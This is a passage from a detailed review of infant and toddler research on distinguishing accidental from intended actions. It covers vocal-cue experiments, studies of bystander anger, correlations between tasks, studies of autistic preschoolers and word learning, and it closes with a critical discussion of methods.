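Sakkalou tried the equal-valence test in her thesis. A native Greek speaker recorded "Nato" and "Ochi" in tones from neutral to positive. Twenty adults rated 40 of the recordings twice, first on how positive or negative they sounded and then on how intentional or accidental. Sakkalou chose two that the adults found equally positive, one that sounded intentional and one that sounded accidental. The intentional one rose and then fell, a melody that linguists associate with finality. The accidental one only rose, which can suggest something unfinished or questionable.

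Nineteen infants, about 18 months old, then watched films like the earlier ones but with the new recordings. They copied 72.1 percent of the intended actions and 69.3 percent of the accidental ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the earlier recordings, which differed in how pleased they sounded, the gap among 17-month-olds had been 26 points.

The valence explanation predicts this result. The sample was small, and a rough calculation from the reported figures puts the true gap between 8 points in favour of the accident and 14 in favour of the intended action. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a modest preference, but probably not one as large as before. Something about the new recordings seems to have removed most of the effect.

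However, the words had changed as well as the valence. The earlier Greek experiments used two different words, but this one used two recordings of "Nato", because those were the two that the adults had rated as equally positive. A toddler who hears the same word twice might reasonably think that the adult is making the same comment twice. The 12-month-olds tested by Esteve-Gibert and colleagues did cope with identical words, but they could also use the shape of the adult's hand.

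In the earlier films, the intentional recording was higher and longer than the accidental one. In the new pair, the accidental recording was much higher, at 427 hertz against 336, and longer, at 1.12 seconds against 0.77. Sakkalou had wanted the two recordings to have similar pitch and to differ mainly in melody, but their pitches differed more than those of the earlier pair. If toddlers like high, drawn-out voices, the new recordings would have drawn them towards the accident and could have cancelled out a preference for the intended action.

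The order in which the infants touched the parts suggests that this may have happened. The thesis gives enough detail to calculate that they began with the intended part on only about 40 percent of their turns, compared with 58 percent for the 17-month-olds in the earlier films. The totals were level because the toy again worked only after the intended action. Infants who began with the accidental part went on to the other part about half the time, compared with only about a quarter of the time for those who began with the intended part.

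Sakkalou did not test whether 40 percent differs from the 50 percent expected by chance, and with so few infants it may not. If the difference is real, toddlers may have found the accidental tone more attractive, even though adults had rated the two tones equally positive.

Sakkalou also gives conflicting ratings for how positive the tones were. In describing the method, she gives both recordings a rating of 2.5 out of 5, but in discussing the results she says she chose recordings rated close to the maximum of 5. If the higher figure is right, the accidental recording may have sounded like delighted surprise, and a toddler who understood it might have had a good reason to copy the accident. She also does not report how accidental that recording sounded to the adults. If it was less clear than the earlier one, even a toddler who was good at reading intentions might have copied both actions.

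Sakkalou doubts that toddlers are unable to tell two positive tones apart. She expected the melody to be informative and suspects that the repeated word distracted them, since children of this age are busy learning words. She concludes that the experiment does not settle whether infants can infer intentions from melody, and recommends using two different words and studying adults first.

Her caution is justified, but the result still somewhat favours the valence explanation, because the preference disappeared when the recordings no longer differed in how positive they sounded to adults. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a version of the experiment that fixes the problems with the word and the pitch.

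### An intended action that makes somebody angry

In *Emotional Eavesdropping*, Repacholi and Meltzoff (2007) tested what toddlers do when a demonstrator's intended action displeases a bystander.

An 18-month-old sits on a parent's lap while an experimenter twice pulls a toy dumbbell apart with a pop. A woman called Nina then comes in, sits down and reads a magazine. The experimenter asks Nina to look and pulls the dumbbell apart again. Nina either responds matter-of-factly or says angrily, "That's aggravating! That's so annoying!" After this exchange, which lasts about seven seconds, Nina falls silent with a neutral face, and the toddler has 20 seconds with the toy. The procedure is the same for a collapsible cup and for a box that buzzes when someone presses its button with a stick.

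Nina's words were too difficult for most 18-month-olds, so they had to rely on her voice and face. They also had little reason to think the action was an accident, because the experimenter did it three times, called Nina's attention to it and never sounded displeased herself. A toddler who copied whatever the experimenter meant to do should therefore have ignored Nina's opinion.

In some groups, Nina became angry but could not see what the toddler did afterwards, because she had left the room or turned her back. Repacholi, Meltzoff and Olsen (2008), in *Infants' Understanding of the Link Between Visual Perception and Emotion*, made the difference subtler by having Nina face the child but look down at a magazine or close her eyes. The table shows how many of the three actions toddlers copied on average.

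| Experiment | Infants | Nina was angry and could see the child | Nina was neutral and could see the child | Nina was angry but could not see the child | Why she could not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repacholi and Meltzoff | 96 | 1.69 | 2.28 | 2.78 | She had left the room |
| Repacholi and Meltzoff | 72 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.71 | Her back was turned |
| Repacholi and colleagues | 72 | 1.42 | 2.21 | 2.29 | She was reading |
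| Repacholi and colleagues | 90 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.10 | Her eyes were closed |

When Nina could see them, toddlers copied 26 to 43 percent fewer actions after she reacted angrily than after she reacted neutrally, so displeasure can discourage them from copying an action that somebody clearly meant to do. When she could not see them, they copied about as much after an angry reaction as after a neutral one, or more. The simplest valence explanation, that Nina's anger just made the action seem unpleasant, doesn't fit these results either, because toddlers should then have avoided the action whether or not she was looking.

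The results with the magazine and the closed eyes are evidence against emotional contagion, the possibility that the toddlers caught Nina's bad mood. A mood they had caught from her should not depend on where she was looking. Their faces are weaker evidence against it. They looked no more negative while she was angry than while she was neutral, but a child can feel uneasy without showing it.

Toddlers looked at Nina longer when her eyes were closed (4.4 of the 20 seconds) than when they were open (3.3 seconds), yet they copied more when her eyes were closed. So they did not copy less when her eyes were open merely because her face distracted them or reminded them of her anger.

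Repacholi and colleagues suggest that toddlers expected Nina to become angry with them too, but only if she saw them do the same thing. In a later review, Repacholi and Meltzoff (2018) likewise present the procedure as a test of whether infants use a person's emotions to predict her behaviour. A toddler might also manage with a simpler rule, such as not repeating what upset somebody while she is watching. This rule still connects her anger with an action and with her gaze, but it doesn't require any idea of why she was upset.

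Younger infants also respond to a bystander's anger. Hennings (2014), in *Do Infants Generalize Other People's Emotional Dispositions Across Contexts?*, tested 72 infants aged 15 months and found that they copied less after a bystander got angry. Repacholi, Meltzoff and colleagues (2014), in *Infant, control thyself*, tested 150 infants of the same age and concluded that they combine several social cues when deciding whether to imitate.

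It is less certain what the toddlers thought Nina was angry about. When she had been angry and could see them, they took three to six seconds on average to touch the toy, compared with about one second after a neutral reaction. They may have decided that the toy itself was bad. Repacholi and colleagues think it more likely that the toddlers connected the anger with the action, because they eventually touched the toy on most turns. Across the four experiments, toddlers whom Nina could see after her outburst refused to touch it on only 54 of 330 turns. But each toy came with only one demonstrated action, so it was hard to tell whether toddlers were avoiding the action or the toy. A toy with two demonstrated actions, only one of which made Nina angry, would give a clearer answer.

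These experiments suggest another reason why a toddler might not copy an accidental action. In the 1998 procedure, the adult who says "Woops!" stays with the child during his turn. He may skip the action because she seemed to dislike it and might see him do it, rather than because he recognises it as a mistake. To test this, the experimenter could close her eyes or leave the room after the demonstration. A toddler who was trying not to displease her should then copy both actions equally, while one who thought the accidental action was a mistake should still leave it out.

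Sakkalou's earlier films come close to this test, because the speaker never appeared and the 17-month-olds still favoured the intended action. However, an experimenter was in the room, and the toddlers may have thought the voice was hers. A dissatisfied "Ochi" is also much milder than a seven-second argument, so toddlers may respond to the two differently.

### Feeling as evidence about a goal

Explanations based on feeling and on intention can both be true. People's reactions depend on whether they got what they wanted, so a displeased voice is evidence that something did not go to plan. A toddler who reasons this way is using valence to work out an intention. According to Sakkalou, a listener can tell from the voice alone whether a person is pleased or displeased, but also has to work out what caused the feeling to infer the intention.

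In a 2017 review, Reschke, Walle and Dukes argue that understanding emotions and understanding other people's minds both involve understanding goals. They say infants understand successful goals at about six months and the feelings that follow from success at about ten months. Skerry and Spelke (2014) found that infants looked longer at a negative reaction when it followed success than when it followed failure, as if they had expected success to be pleasing.

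Those infants could see whether the goal had been reached and had to judge whether the feeling matched the outcome. In the toy task, toddlers hear the feeling and have to infer what the adult wanted. Infants might be able to do the first well before the second.

An adult who fails and becomes frustrated provides a better test of whether toddlers work backwards from her feelings to what she intended. If displeasure simply discourages copying, toddlers should be less inclined to do what she was attempting. If they take her frustration as a sign that she wanted a different result, they should be more inclined to produce that result themselves.

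In Reschke's *Examining the interconnection between social cognition and emotion understanding* (2018), an experimenter repeatedly tried and failed to do something with each of five objects, reacting to every failure with either frustration or a neutral expression. The 18-month-olds completed the action she had attempted more often when she had been frustrated (p = .03), but the 15-month-olds did not.

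This is modest evidence that an adult's expressed emotion helps older toddlers identify the adult's goal. Frustration may also have made the demonstration more interesting, or put toddlers off the failed movement so that they tried something else. They might then have happened on the intended action, since the objects themselves can suggest what to do. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that toddlers simply do less of whatever an adult seems unhappy about.

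### A lucky accident

Another useful test would be an accident that pleases the adult. She might pull a toy's handle on purpose, then bump its lever by mistake and say "Oh!" in a delighted voice when a light comes on. A toddler who copies whatever sounded pleasant should choose the lever, and one who copies only what the adult meant to do should choose the handle.

If the toddler uses the adult's delight to work out what she wanted, his choice of which part to copy should depend on what she was trying to do. If she pulled the handle to turn on the light, her accident with the lever achieved that goal, and the lever is the sensible part to copy. If she pulled the handle to open a lid, the light was a pleasant surprise but the lid is still shut, so a toddler who wants to finish what she started should pull the handle.

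| How the toddler chooses | She was trying to turn on the light | She was trying to open the lid |
|---|---|---|
| Copies what sounded pleasant | Lever | Lever |
| Copies only what she meant to do | Handle | Handle |
| Uses her feeling to work out whether she reached her goal | Lever | Handle |

If toddlers chose the lever after a lucky accident, they might be following the pleasant voice, or they might understand that the bump was an accident and also see that it worked. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would have to give some toddlers the version with the light and others the version with the lid, and see whether her goal changed their choice.

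She would also have to make sure that the toy's appeal didn't determine what toddlers did. A toddler may want to see the light regardless of what the adult wanted, so the lid should hide something just as interesting. The hidden control and varied orders of the 1998 experiment would help too.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment with toddlers. The closest case is an adult who laughs after a mistake, but a child may take the laughter to mean that the adult was joking and did it on purpose.

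## Whether the same infants pass other tests of intention

A toddler who only follows the more pleasant voice can do well in the two-action task, but not in one where the adult's voice never changes. A toddler who skips accidents because she understands that people act for a purpose should do well in both. Researchers can therefore give the same infants two tasks with different cues and check whether those who do well in one also do well in the other.

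Sakkalou and colleagues compared two tests of intention in the same 37 infants. At 14 months, the infants heard the Greek words and, as a group, showed no clear preference. A month earlier, they had played a game with toy animals in which they could tell what the adult was trying to do only from the objects. The researchers wanted an age at which some infants already copied selectively and others did not, because the comparison depends on differences between infants.

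The approach comes from a study of 10-month-olds by Sommerville and Woodward. As a group, those infants showed no sensitivity to an adult's goal when they watched her reach for a toy. But those who looked longer when her goal changed than when her method changed also acted in a more goal-directed way themselves.

### Toy animals with somewhere to go

The experimenter says "Look what I can do with this one," picks up one of three toy animals and makes it hop along a wooden board while making a sound such as "tat, tat, tat". In one round, two small houses stand at the far end of the board, and she puts the animal in one of them. In another, two towers stand there, and she puts the animal on top of one. In the remaining round the board is bare, and she leaves the animal in the same place. Then the infant has a turn.

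The hopping is the same each time, but its apparent purpose changes. When there is a house, the hopping looks like a way of getting the animal home, so an infant who has understood the goal should put the animal in the house and needn't make it hop. On the bare board, the hopping itself seems to be the goal. One objection is that infants like putting things into containers whatever the adult was doing. The towers partly answer this, because a tower doesn't contain anything. But a toy can still be stood on a tower, so the objects themselves may explain some of the infants' behaviour.

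The infants copied as the researchers expected. With the houses, 13 infants put the animal inside and 3 made it hop. With the towers, 11 put it on top and 4 made it hop. On the bare board, 7 made it hop and 1 put it at the far end.

Each infant received a score between 0 and 1 for the share of their copying that fitted the adult's apparent goal. In the two-action task, this was the number of intended actions the infant copied divided by the total number of actions they copied. A score of 0.5 meant no preference.

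### How the scores can agree when the group shows nothing

The infants' average score on the two-action task was .52, which shows almost no preference. Yet their scores on the two tasks correlated at r = .46. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and 1 means that the two rise together perfectly. With only 37 infants, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .16 to .68.

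Infants' scores on two tests can correlate even when the group average on one test shows no preference. Suppose half the infants copy six intended actions for every four accidental ones, and the other half do the reverse. The group average is even, but if the animal game separates the same two halves a month earlier, the two scores will still correlate.

It is more plausible that some infants understand the tone and the others choose at random than that half of them prefer accidents. The group average would then be slightly above .5, which is consistent with the results, since a sample of 37 infants with an average of .52 could easily come from a population with a true average of .58.

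The table shows how many infants fell into each combination.

| Two-action task at 14 months | Animal game at 13 months: below 0.5 | Animal game: exactly 0.5 | Animal game: above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied more accidental actions | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Copied both equally | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Copied more intended actions | 2 | 1 | 13 |

Of the 21 infants who had followed the adult's goal in the animal game, 13 later favoured the intended actions and 5 the accidental ones. Of the 13 infants with low scores in that game, only 2 favoured the intended actions and 9 the accidental ones. Sakkalou and colleagues concluded that infants were using a general ability to interpret behaviour in terms of intentions, because a child who responded only to houses or only to voices would not be expected to do well in both tests.

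### Infants who did nothing

That conclusion depends heavily on the infants with low scores in the animal game, and 10 of those 13 had not copied anything. Some took the animals but did nothing with them that the researchers could score. The published average of .60 implies that infants who copied nothing were given a zero, the same score as an infant who always made the animal hop when there was a house and never when there wasn't. But an infant who just holds a toy pig may be shy, tired or happy holding it, so his zero doesn't show that he misunderstood the adult.

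At least six of the nine infants in the table's top left cell must have been among these ten. Without the ten, 27 infants remain, of whom 21 scored above 0.5 and six did not. Any correlation among the infants who took part would therefore depend on comparing 21 infants with only six. Their scores were also based on few responses, because the published averages work out at only 39 scored responses to 111 demonstrations.

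Willingness to join in could also raise a score on the two-action task, because the toy again worked only after the intended action. Among infants who ignore the voice, an eager one who always tries the other part when nothing happens would score about .67, and a passive one who stops after one part would score about .50. The averages were .59 for infants who had scored above 0.5 in the animal game and .43 for the rest, a gap of about the same size.

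Eagerness doesn't explain why the second group fell below .50. That may have been chance, since 16 infants choosing at random would average at least that far from .50 about 6 percent of the time. If their true average was .50, the true gap between the groups and the true correlation were both smaller than those in the data.

*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* cites another study by the same five researchers that linked infants' imitation to extraversion. Outgoing infants may be more willing to take a turn in front of a stranger at both 13 and 14 months, regardless of what they understand about her intentions.

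Sakkalou and colleagues checked whether attention explained the link. They measured how much of each demonstration the infants watched and found no significant relation between watching and selective copying in either task. It is therefore unlikely that the high scorers had simply watched much more closely. Attention could still have a modest effect, which a sample of 37 would often miss. The check also provides little evidence about willingness, since an infant can watch a whole demonstration and then choose not to act.

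Age is a less likely explanation, because at each session the oldest infant was no more than about a month older than the youngest. Memory is harder to dismiss, because both tasks require an infant to remember what the adult did, and the two-action task also requires remembering which sound followed which movement. A third task that involved copying but no judgement about intentions would have helped. If infants who did well on that task also did well on the other two, their success would be weaker evidence that they understood intentions.

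### Failed attempts

Kara Olineck and Diane Poulin-Dubois, at Concordia University in Montreal, had already compared two tests of intention in a 2005 study, which Sakkalou and colleagues describe. In it, 14-month-olds did a variation on the two-action task and also Meltzoff's task, in which an adult tries and fails to do something. If both tasks drew on the same understanding of intentions, infants who skipped the accidents should also have tended to complete the failed attempts, but the study found no relation between the two.

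The study also replicated the two-action result outside Cardiff. Infants between 14 and 18 months copied more intended actions than accidental ones, though they were less likely to do so before 16 months. The study may therefore have found no relation at 14 months only because few infants that young could do the two-action task. But the infants in the Cardiff comparison were just as young, and their scores did correlate.

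Olineck and Poulin-Dubois suggested that the vocal task and the failed-attempt task call for different skills, because the adult comments on her actions only in the vocal task. Sakkalou and colleagues disagree, because scores on their animal game correlated with scores on the vocal task even though the adult's voice in the game gave no information about which part of the action mattered. They think it more likely that the failed-attempt task doesn't measure an understanding of intentions, because infants can complete a failed attempt by learning what the objects do.

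Work by Huang and colleagues independently supports this view, but the same objection applies to the animal game. If a cylinder can prompt an infant to drop beads into it, a little house can prompt an infant to put an animal inside. The animal game correlated with the vocal task and the failed-attempt task did not, but that is not a good enough reason to accept only the animal game as a test of intention.

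There is also a duller explanation. A toddler's score on a short task depends partly on luck, and luck in one task has nothing to do with luck in another. The correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the underlying abilities, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two tasks. A reliability of 1 means that the scores contain no luck, and 0 means that they contain nothing else. If the abilities correlated at .6 and each task had a reliability of .5, the expected correlation would be only .3. A study with 37 infants would fail to find a correlation of that size more than half the time. A single null result at 14 months is therefore weak evidence that the abilities are separate.

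More recent work in Montreal suggests that the failed-attempt task draws partly on something more general than reading intentions. In *I wanna be like you* (2025), 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months did the failed-attempt task and also repeated short sequences of actions that an adult had carried out successfully, such as putting a teddy bear to bed with a pillow and blanket. Scores on the two tasks were correlated, although the second is mainly a test of memory and gives the infant no unfulfilled intention to work out.

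Willingness to copy can't be the whole explanation either. The same infants watched an adult add a needless step when opening boxes, such as tapping the lid first. Copying the needless step had no clear relation to the other two kinds of copying. If some infants had been keener to copy whatever they saw, they should have scored higher on all three.

Results have also been uneven across tasks that don't all depend on copying. In *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind*, 18-month-olds took two sets of tests, each covering intentions, desires, true beliefs and false beliefs. The paper reports "disunity in performance across paradigms" in its subtitle. An infant may therefore seem to understand an intention in one kind of test but not in another, and researchers who rely on a single task may mistake skill at that task for wider understanding.

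### From infancy to age four

In 2007, Olineck and Poulin-Dubois reported on children they had tested at 14 and 18 months and again at about four. As infants, the children did a copying task that measured their understanding of intentional actions. At four, they played a game that tested whether they could tell what somebody meant to do. They also either did a false-belief task, in which they had to predict what a person would do when she was wrong about the facts, or answered a broader set of questions about what other people want, know and feel.

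Infants who did better on the copying task showed a better understanding of intention at age four. A passing state, such as tiredness on the day of the test, is less likely to explain a link across years than one across a single month. Temperament could still explain some of it, though, because a confident, cooperative infant may well become a confident, cooperative preschooler.

At 32 months, the researchers also measured how often the children used words for inner states, such as "want", "think" and "sad". Children who used more of these words did much better on the later tests of understanding other people's minds. Talking about wants and thoughts may help a child reason about them, or a child who already reasons well about minds may have more use for the words. General language skill could help with both the words and the tests, since a four-year-old has to follow a story or a question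 to answer it. The researchers therefore measured vocabulary too, so that they could separate an early grasp of intentions from early skill with language.

One would expect such links over time if Carpenter and colleagues were right that adult social understanding begins with an infant's understanding of intentions. The links do not show that the early understanding causes the later one.

### "Whoops!" as one item in a longer test

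Elena Hoicka and her colleagues used a version of the two-action task to help check *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a questionnaire on which parents answer yes or no to 21 questions about what their child understands. To check the parents' answers, the researchers gave 84 children aged 3 to 46 months up to 11 short tests each. The seventh was the "Whoops!" test with the flap and the button, which a child passed by pressing only the button.

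Children under one passed an average of 1.65 of the 11 tests, one-year-olds 3.48, two-year-olds 5.19 and three-year-olds 6.68. The published scores by age are only for all 11 tests combined, so they don't show at what age most children passed the "Whoops!" test.

Of all 11 tests, this one had the strongest correlation with the total score, at .78, but that figure overstates how closely skipping a mistake goes with other kinds of social understanding. The total includes the test itself, and almost any two abilities that improve between 3 and 46 months will correlate. The researchers also stopped after a child had failed three tests in a row, so a baby who failed the fourth, fifth and sixth counted as failing the "Whoops!" test without ever taking it. The next strongest correlation, .75, was for a test in which the child only had to copy an adult patting a box. Understanding a mistake may therefore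 have mattered less than being old enough and willing enough to copy.

Parents' answers provide a separate estimate of when children understand mistakes. Hoicka and colleagues combined reports on about 1,000 children to calculate the age at which a given share of parents would answer yes.

| What the parent reports | A quarter of children | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies others to achieve the same goal | 4–5 months | 6–7 months | 8–9 months |
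| Acts on purpose, not by trial and error | 6–7 months | 8–9 months | 12–13 months |
| Is aware of own mistakes | 10–11 months | 12–13 months | 16–17 months |
| Understands other people's mistakes | 16–17 months | 18–19 months | 22–23 months |

Parents report that children notice their own mistakes about six months before they understand other people's. By their reports, it takes until 18 to 19 months for half of children to understand other people's mistakes, and most infants in the two-action experiments were younger than that. The two kinds of evidence need not conflict. Parents were asked whether their child understands what it means for somebody to drop a plate by accident, and an infant may leave a lever alone without understanding that much. Parents may also hesitate to answer yes until the child can say something about the plate.

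The parents' totals correlated with the laboratory totals at .75, or .41 after controlling for age, so parents can tell to some extent whether their child is ahead of others of the same age. But these totals combine all the questions and tests, and Hoicka and colleagues did not report whether the children who understood mistakes, according to their parents, were the ones who left the flap alone.

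Hoicka and colleagues also left out 26 children who didn't want to take part, some of whom said so and others cried. Sakkalou and colleagues had kept every infant, so they had to give scores to ten who did nothing. Leaving such children out avoids that problem, but the results then describe only children who are willing to play with a stranger. Hoicka and colleagues acknowledge that these children may be more outgoing or have better social skills.

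## Autistic preschoolers who copied the accidents too

Young children often look back and forth between something interesting and a nearby adult, as if to share it. Autistic children do this less on average, and many find it harder to work out what other people know or believe. Tomasello and colleagues have argued that both abilities build on an understanding of intentions. If so, we might expect autistic children to have more trouble telling accidents from intended actions.

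In *Imitation of Intentional and Accidental Actions by Children with Autism*, D'Entremont and Yazbek (2007) gave 17 autistic preschoolers the "There!" and "Whoops!" task. As a group, the children copied almost as many accidental actions as intended ones, and most often they did exactly what the adult had done.

### Why failed attempts were not enough

Autistic children had already done well on failed-attempt tasks. *Understanding of others' intentions in children with autism* (Carpenter, Pennington and Rogers, 2001) found no significant difference between autistic children and children with other developmental delays, all aged two and a half to five.

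D'Entremont and Yazbek doubted that this success showed an understanding of intentions. In one condition of the 2001 study, the adult handled a nearby part of the object and never attempted the intended action. The autistic children's scores were not reliably lower in this condition than after a failed attempt, so perhaps any handling that drew their attention to the object would have been enough to prompt the intended action. Berger (2013), in *A Further Investigation of Goal-Directed Intention Understanding in Young Children with Autism*, is less convinced by this explanation. The children performed the intended action more than twice as often after a failed attempt, and with only 11 in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

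They chose the two-action task because attention to the object is no help there.

### What the children copied

Each child had two turns with each of six toys, with two toys for each of the three orders used in 1998. D'Entremont and Yazbek matched the autistic children, the children with developmental delays and the older typically developing children on how much language they understood. They added a younger group of typically developing children for comparison with the earlier experiments.

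| Group | Average age | Intended actions copied | Accidental actions copied | Children who copied more intended than accidental actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 4 years 5 months | 75% | 67% | 7 of 17 |
| Developmental delay | 5 years 1 month | 79% | 50% | 4 of 6 |
| Older typical | 3 years 4 months | 97% | 52% | 12 of 14 |
| Younger typical | 1 year 4 months | 86% | 43% | 17 of 20 |

The autistic children's 8-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the size of the gap differed reliably across the four groups. The autistic children copied both actions in the order shown on 60 percent of turns when the accident came first, 53 percent when it came second, and 62 percent when the adult meant both actions. Her "Whoops!" therefore seems to have made little difference to how often they copied both actions.

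However, seven of the autistic children copied more intended actions than accidental ones, so the group average covers both selective and unselective children.

The older typical children also copied many accidents. Judging from the published percentages, they performed both actions on about half their turns, while the autistic children did so on about two-thirds of the turns on which they did anything. The groups differed more when a child performed only one action. The older typical children almost always performed the intended one, while the autistic children did so roughly two times in three, close to the figures for the infants in Cardiff. The autistic children's preference is based on only about 40 turns and may be due to chance. These estimates also depend on the totals including turns on which a child did nothing. D'Entremont and Yazbek say they left those turns out, but the autistic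 group's figures don't add up unless they are included.

### Attention to the toy

D'Entremont and Yazbek explained the autistic children's behaviour mainly by stimulus enhancement, in which the adult's handling draws a child's attention to parts of the toy. The children noticed that both parts moved, and then moved both. On more than 80 percent of turns they looked in anticipation towards where the end result would appear, as the other groups did, so they were not copying blindly. On this account, the children wanted the lights and knew which parts to try, but did not use the adult's words and manner to choose between them.

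The autistic children also looked and smiled at the experimenter less than the others did, in the roughly two-thirds of sessions where the camera had caught the child's face. D'Entremont and Yazbek link this to an idea from Sally Rogers and colleagues that children copy partly to learn how things work and partly to connect with people, and that autism mainly affects the second.

Enhancement doesn't explain the order of the children's actions very well. A child who has only learned that two parts are interesting should be equally likely to start with either one. The autistic children usually did both actions in the order they had seen, so they must have remembered something about the sequence.

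### Other reasons to copy everything

Exact copying was also the only approach that made every toy work. As in 1998, adding an accidental action did not stop a toy from working. But when the adult had meant both actions, the toy worked only if the child did both in the right order. A child who copied just one action would therefore have failed to make a third of the toys work.

Before the test, the children had also practised exact copying. The experimenter turned a dial and pressed a button, and taught each child to do the same in the same order. Fourteen of the 17 autistic children learned to do this, but only 5 of the 20 younger typical children did. An autistic child might reasonably have concluded that they were supposed to copy whatever the adult did, while many of the younger typical children had not learned this. But 13 of the 14 older typical children also learned the sequence, and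 they still copied far more intended actions than accidental ones. The practice therefore can't explain the whole difference, unless the autistic children took its lesson more seriously.

The other children copied both actions more often when the adult had meant both, but this is weak evidence that they were following her intentions, because those toys needed both actions to work.

If autistic children preferred exact copying, they should also copy needless steps more than other children do. Marsh, Pearson and colleagues found that autistic children copied such steps less than other children did when the objects were familiar. In another study, which Marsh and colleagues discuss, autistic and typical children copied needless steps on new objects equally often. The toys in the 2007 experiment were also new, so the children may have copied more because they had to learn how the toys worked.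 But autistic children copied no more than others in that other study, where the objects were new too.

The children may have copied the accidents partly because they looked less at the adult's face. That can't be the full explanation, because they could still hear her and she had tried to show little facial expression. But looking up might have helped a child notice that she was commenting on what she had just done.

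When the adult handed over the toy, she said "Now you make it work" or "Your turn", which left some room for interpretation. A child who heard the first might look for the action that mattered, while one who heard the second might think he should repeat everything she had done, including what he knew was a mistake.

### The children and the comparison groups

The main weakness is the small number of children. The developmental delay group had six children, four of whom had Down syndrome, so one unusual child could change the result considerably. The group's preference for intended actions was only just significant (p = .05).

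The autistic children may also not have been typical of autistic preschoolers. All had been diagnosed by a paediatrician or paediatric neurologist, but when the researchers later used video of the session to score them on a standard rating scale, their average was below the clinical cut-off of 30. D'Entremont and Yazbek suggest that the session gave the children little chance to show some of the behaviour on the scale, such as unusual responses to taste or smell. They later posted a questionnaire to the families, and the autistic children's average on it was within the autism range, but only 41 percent of their families replied.

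A different person demonstrated the toys to the younger typical children, so a clearer "Whoops!" or a more inviting manner might partly explain their high scores. The other three groups saw the same demonstrator, but the researchers tested the autistic children in a familiar place, such as home or school, and the typical children in a laboratory.

Berger also criticises the matching, because D'Entremont and Yazbek did not measure general mental development and some children did not finish the language test. Among the children who had language scores, the scores were almost unrelated to how selectively they copied (both correlations were about .05 in size). Language is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a difference in memory or general reasoning is still possible.

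### Later tests with voices and faces

Later studies support the idea that many autistic children use an adult's social cues less, but they don't support the idea that autistic children in general can't tell an accident from an intended action. In one of Berger's tasks, which required no copying, an experimenter handed the child toy balls one at a time, but occasionally the child didn't get one. Sometimes she teasingly held the ball out and pulled it back with a smile. At other times she dropped it, looked surprised and frustrated, and said "hmmm" in a confused tone.

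Fifteen autistic children, about four and a half years old on average, looked away from the game in 70 percent of the short intervals after teasing and 53 percent of those after an accident. For 15 typical two-year-olds with similar mental ages and language, the figures were 67 and 32 percent. Both groups looked away more often after teasing, but the difference was smaller among the autistic children. The two groups did about equally well on a failed-attempt task.

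Berger chose looking away as the measure because it was the only behaviour that clearly distinguished teasing from accidents in the typical group. That choice favours the typical children, since a measure picked because it shows a large difference in one group will tend to show a smaller one in another. The ball also moved differently when the experimenter pulled it back than when she dropped it, so the children may have recognised the accidents partly from its movement rather than from her voice or expression.

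In another experiment, the adult's words were closer to "Whoops!" *Relational Vocabulary in Preschoolers with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Parish-Morris, 2011) tested 17 autistic children and 17 typical children aged three to six. The experimenter tried and failed three times to do something with two toys, saying things like "Oh no!" and "Oops!" When the action was ordinary, such as hammering pegs, the autistic children completed it 88 percent of the time and the typical children 97 percent. When it was odd, such as putting a toy train in a cooking pot, the autistic children completed it 68 percent of the time and the typical children 88 percent.

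Only three autistic children copied the failed movement in the odd task, each of them once. This seems inconsistent with a general habit of copying whatever an adult does. But the experimenter had asked, "Can you help me? Can you do it for me?", which expresses what she wanted much more clearly than "Your turn" does. Parish-Morris considers whether the three children thought the failures were part of a game, but doubts it because the experimenter sounded unhappy about the failures. The experiment had no silent version, so it doesn't show whether her exclamations helped the other children.

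Exact copying did appear again in a study without vocal cues. Somogyi, Király and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding goals and intentions in low-functioning autism*, worked with autistic children who did not speak. The adult did something unusual, such as pushing a button with her forehead, and the children could tell what she intended only from the situation. The autistic children copied her exactly whatever her intention, while typical children copied selectively. Children with Down syndrome copied exactly about as often as they copied only the intended action. Trouble with voices therefore can't be the only reason some autistic children copy exactly.

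Autistic children also don't seem to have a general difficulty with expressions of feeling. Vivanti and colleagues (*Intact and Impaired Mechanisms of Action Understanding in Autism*, 2011) tracked the eye movements of 18 autistic and 18 typical children. The autistic children used a person's emotional expressions to infer her intentions much as the typical children did. They had far more trouble using a turn of her head, which shows what she is attending to. Such a child might recognise the displeasure in "Whoops!" and still not know which movement it was about.

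Evidence about voices alone comes mostly from adults, who have had much longer than preschoolers to learn what tones mean. *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults* (2024) found no significant difference in how the two groups interpreted an uncertain-sounding voice. The paper cautions that autistic adults may work out deliberately what other people hear without effort, and that an experiment gives them time to do so. A preschooler with a toy in front of him may spend less time thinking about the voice.

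Newer work on children has focused on copying in general. *Is developmental imitation related to rational imitation in young children with ASD?* (2025) measured whether children copied an adult's unusual action more when the circumstances gave her no obvious reason for it. Autistic children who copied more spontaneously also did better on this measure, even after accounting for cognitive ability, but copying on instruction had no clear relation to it. Experimenters who train children to copy before the test, as D'Entremont and Yazbek did, may therefore miss some of what the children would do unprompted. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the "There!" and "Whoops!" task with a larger group of autistic children.

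## Learning a new word from an adult who makes a mistake first

In the toy experiments, a toddler may recognise a mistake and still be tempted to copy it. Word-learning experiments partly avoid this problem. An adult says a new word, makes a mistake, and then does what she meant to do. The child later shows what he thinks the word means. Two-year-olds take it to refer to what the adult intended, even though the mistake came first, and 18-month-olds do the same when the word is the name of an object.

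Toddlers need some way to tell accidents from intended actions because adults often name an action before doing it. Tomasello and Kruger (1992), in *Joint attention on actions*, studied 24 children at 15 and 21 months and found that their mothers most often said a verb before the action. A father might say "Let's open it", drop the jar, pick it up and then unscrew the lid. A child who attached "open" to the next thing that happened would think it meant dropping. Even without a mishap, it can be hard to tell where the named action begins and ends. *Seeking Meaning* (2025) gives the example of "pick", which a child may hear while somebody reaches for an object, grabs it and lifts it.

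### "Let's go twang it"

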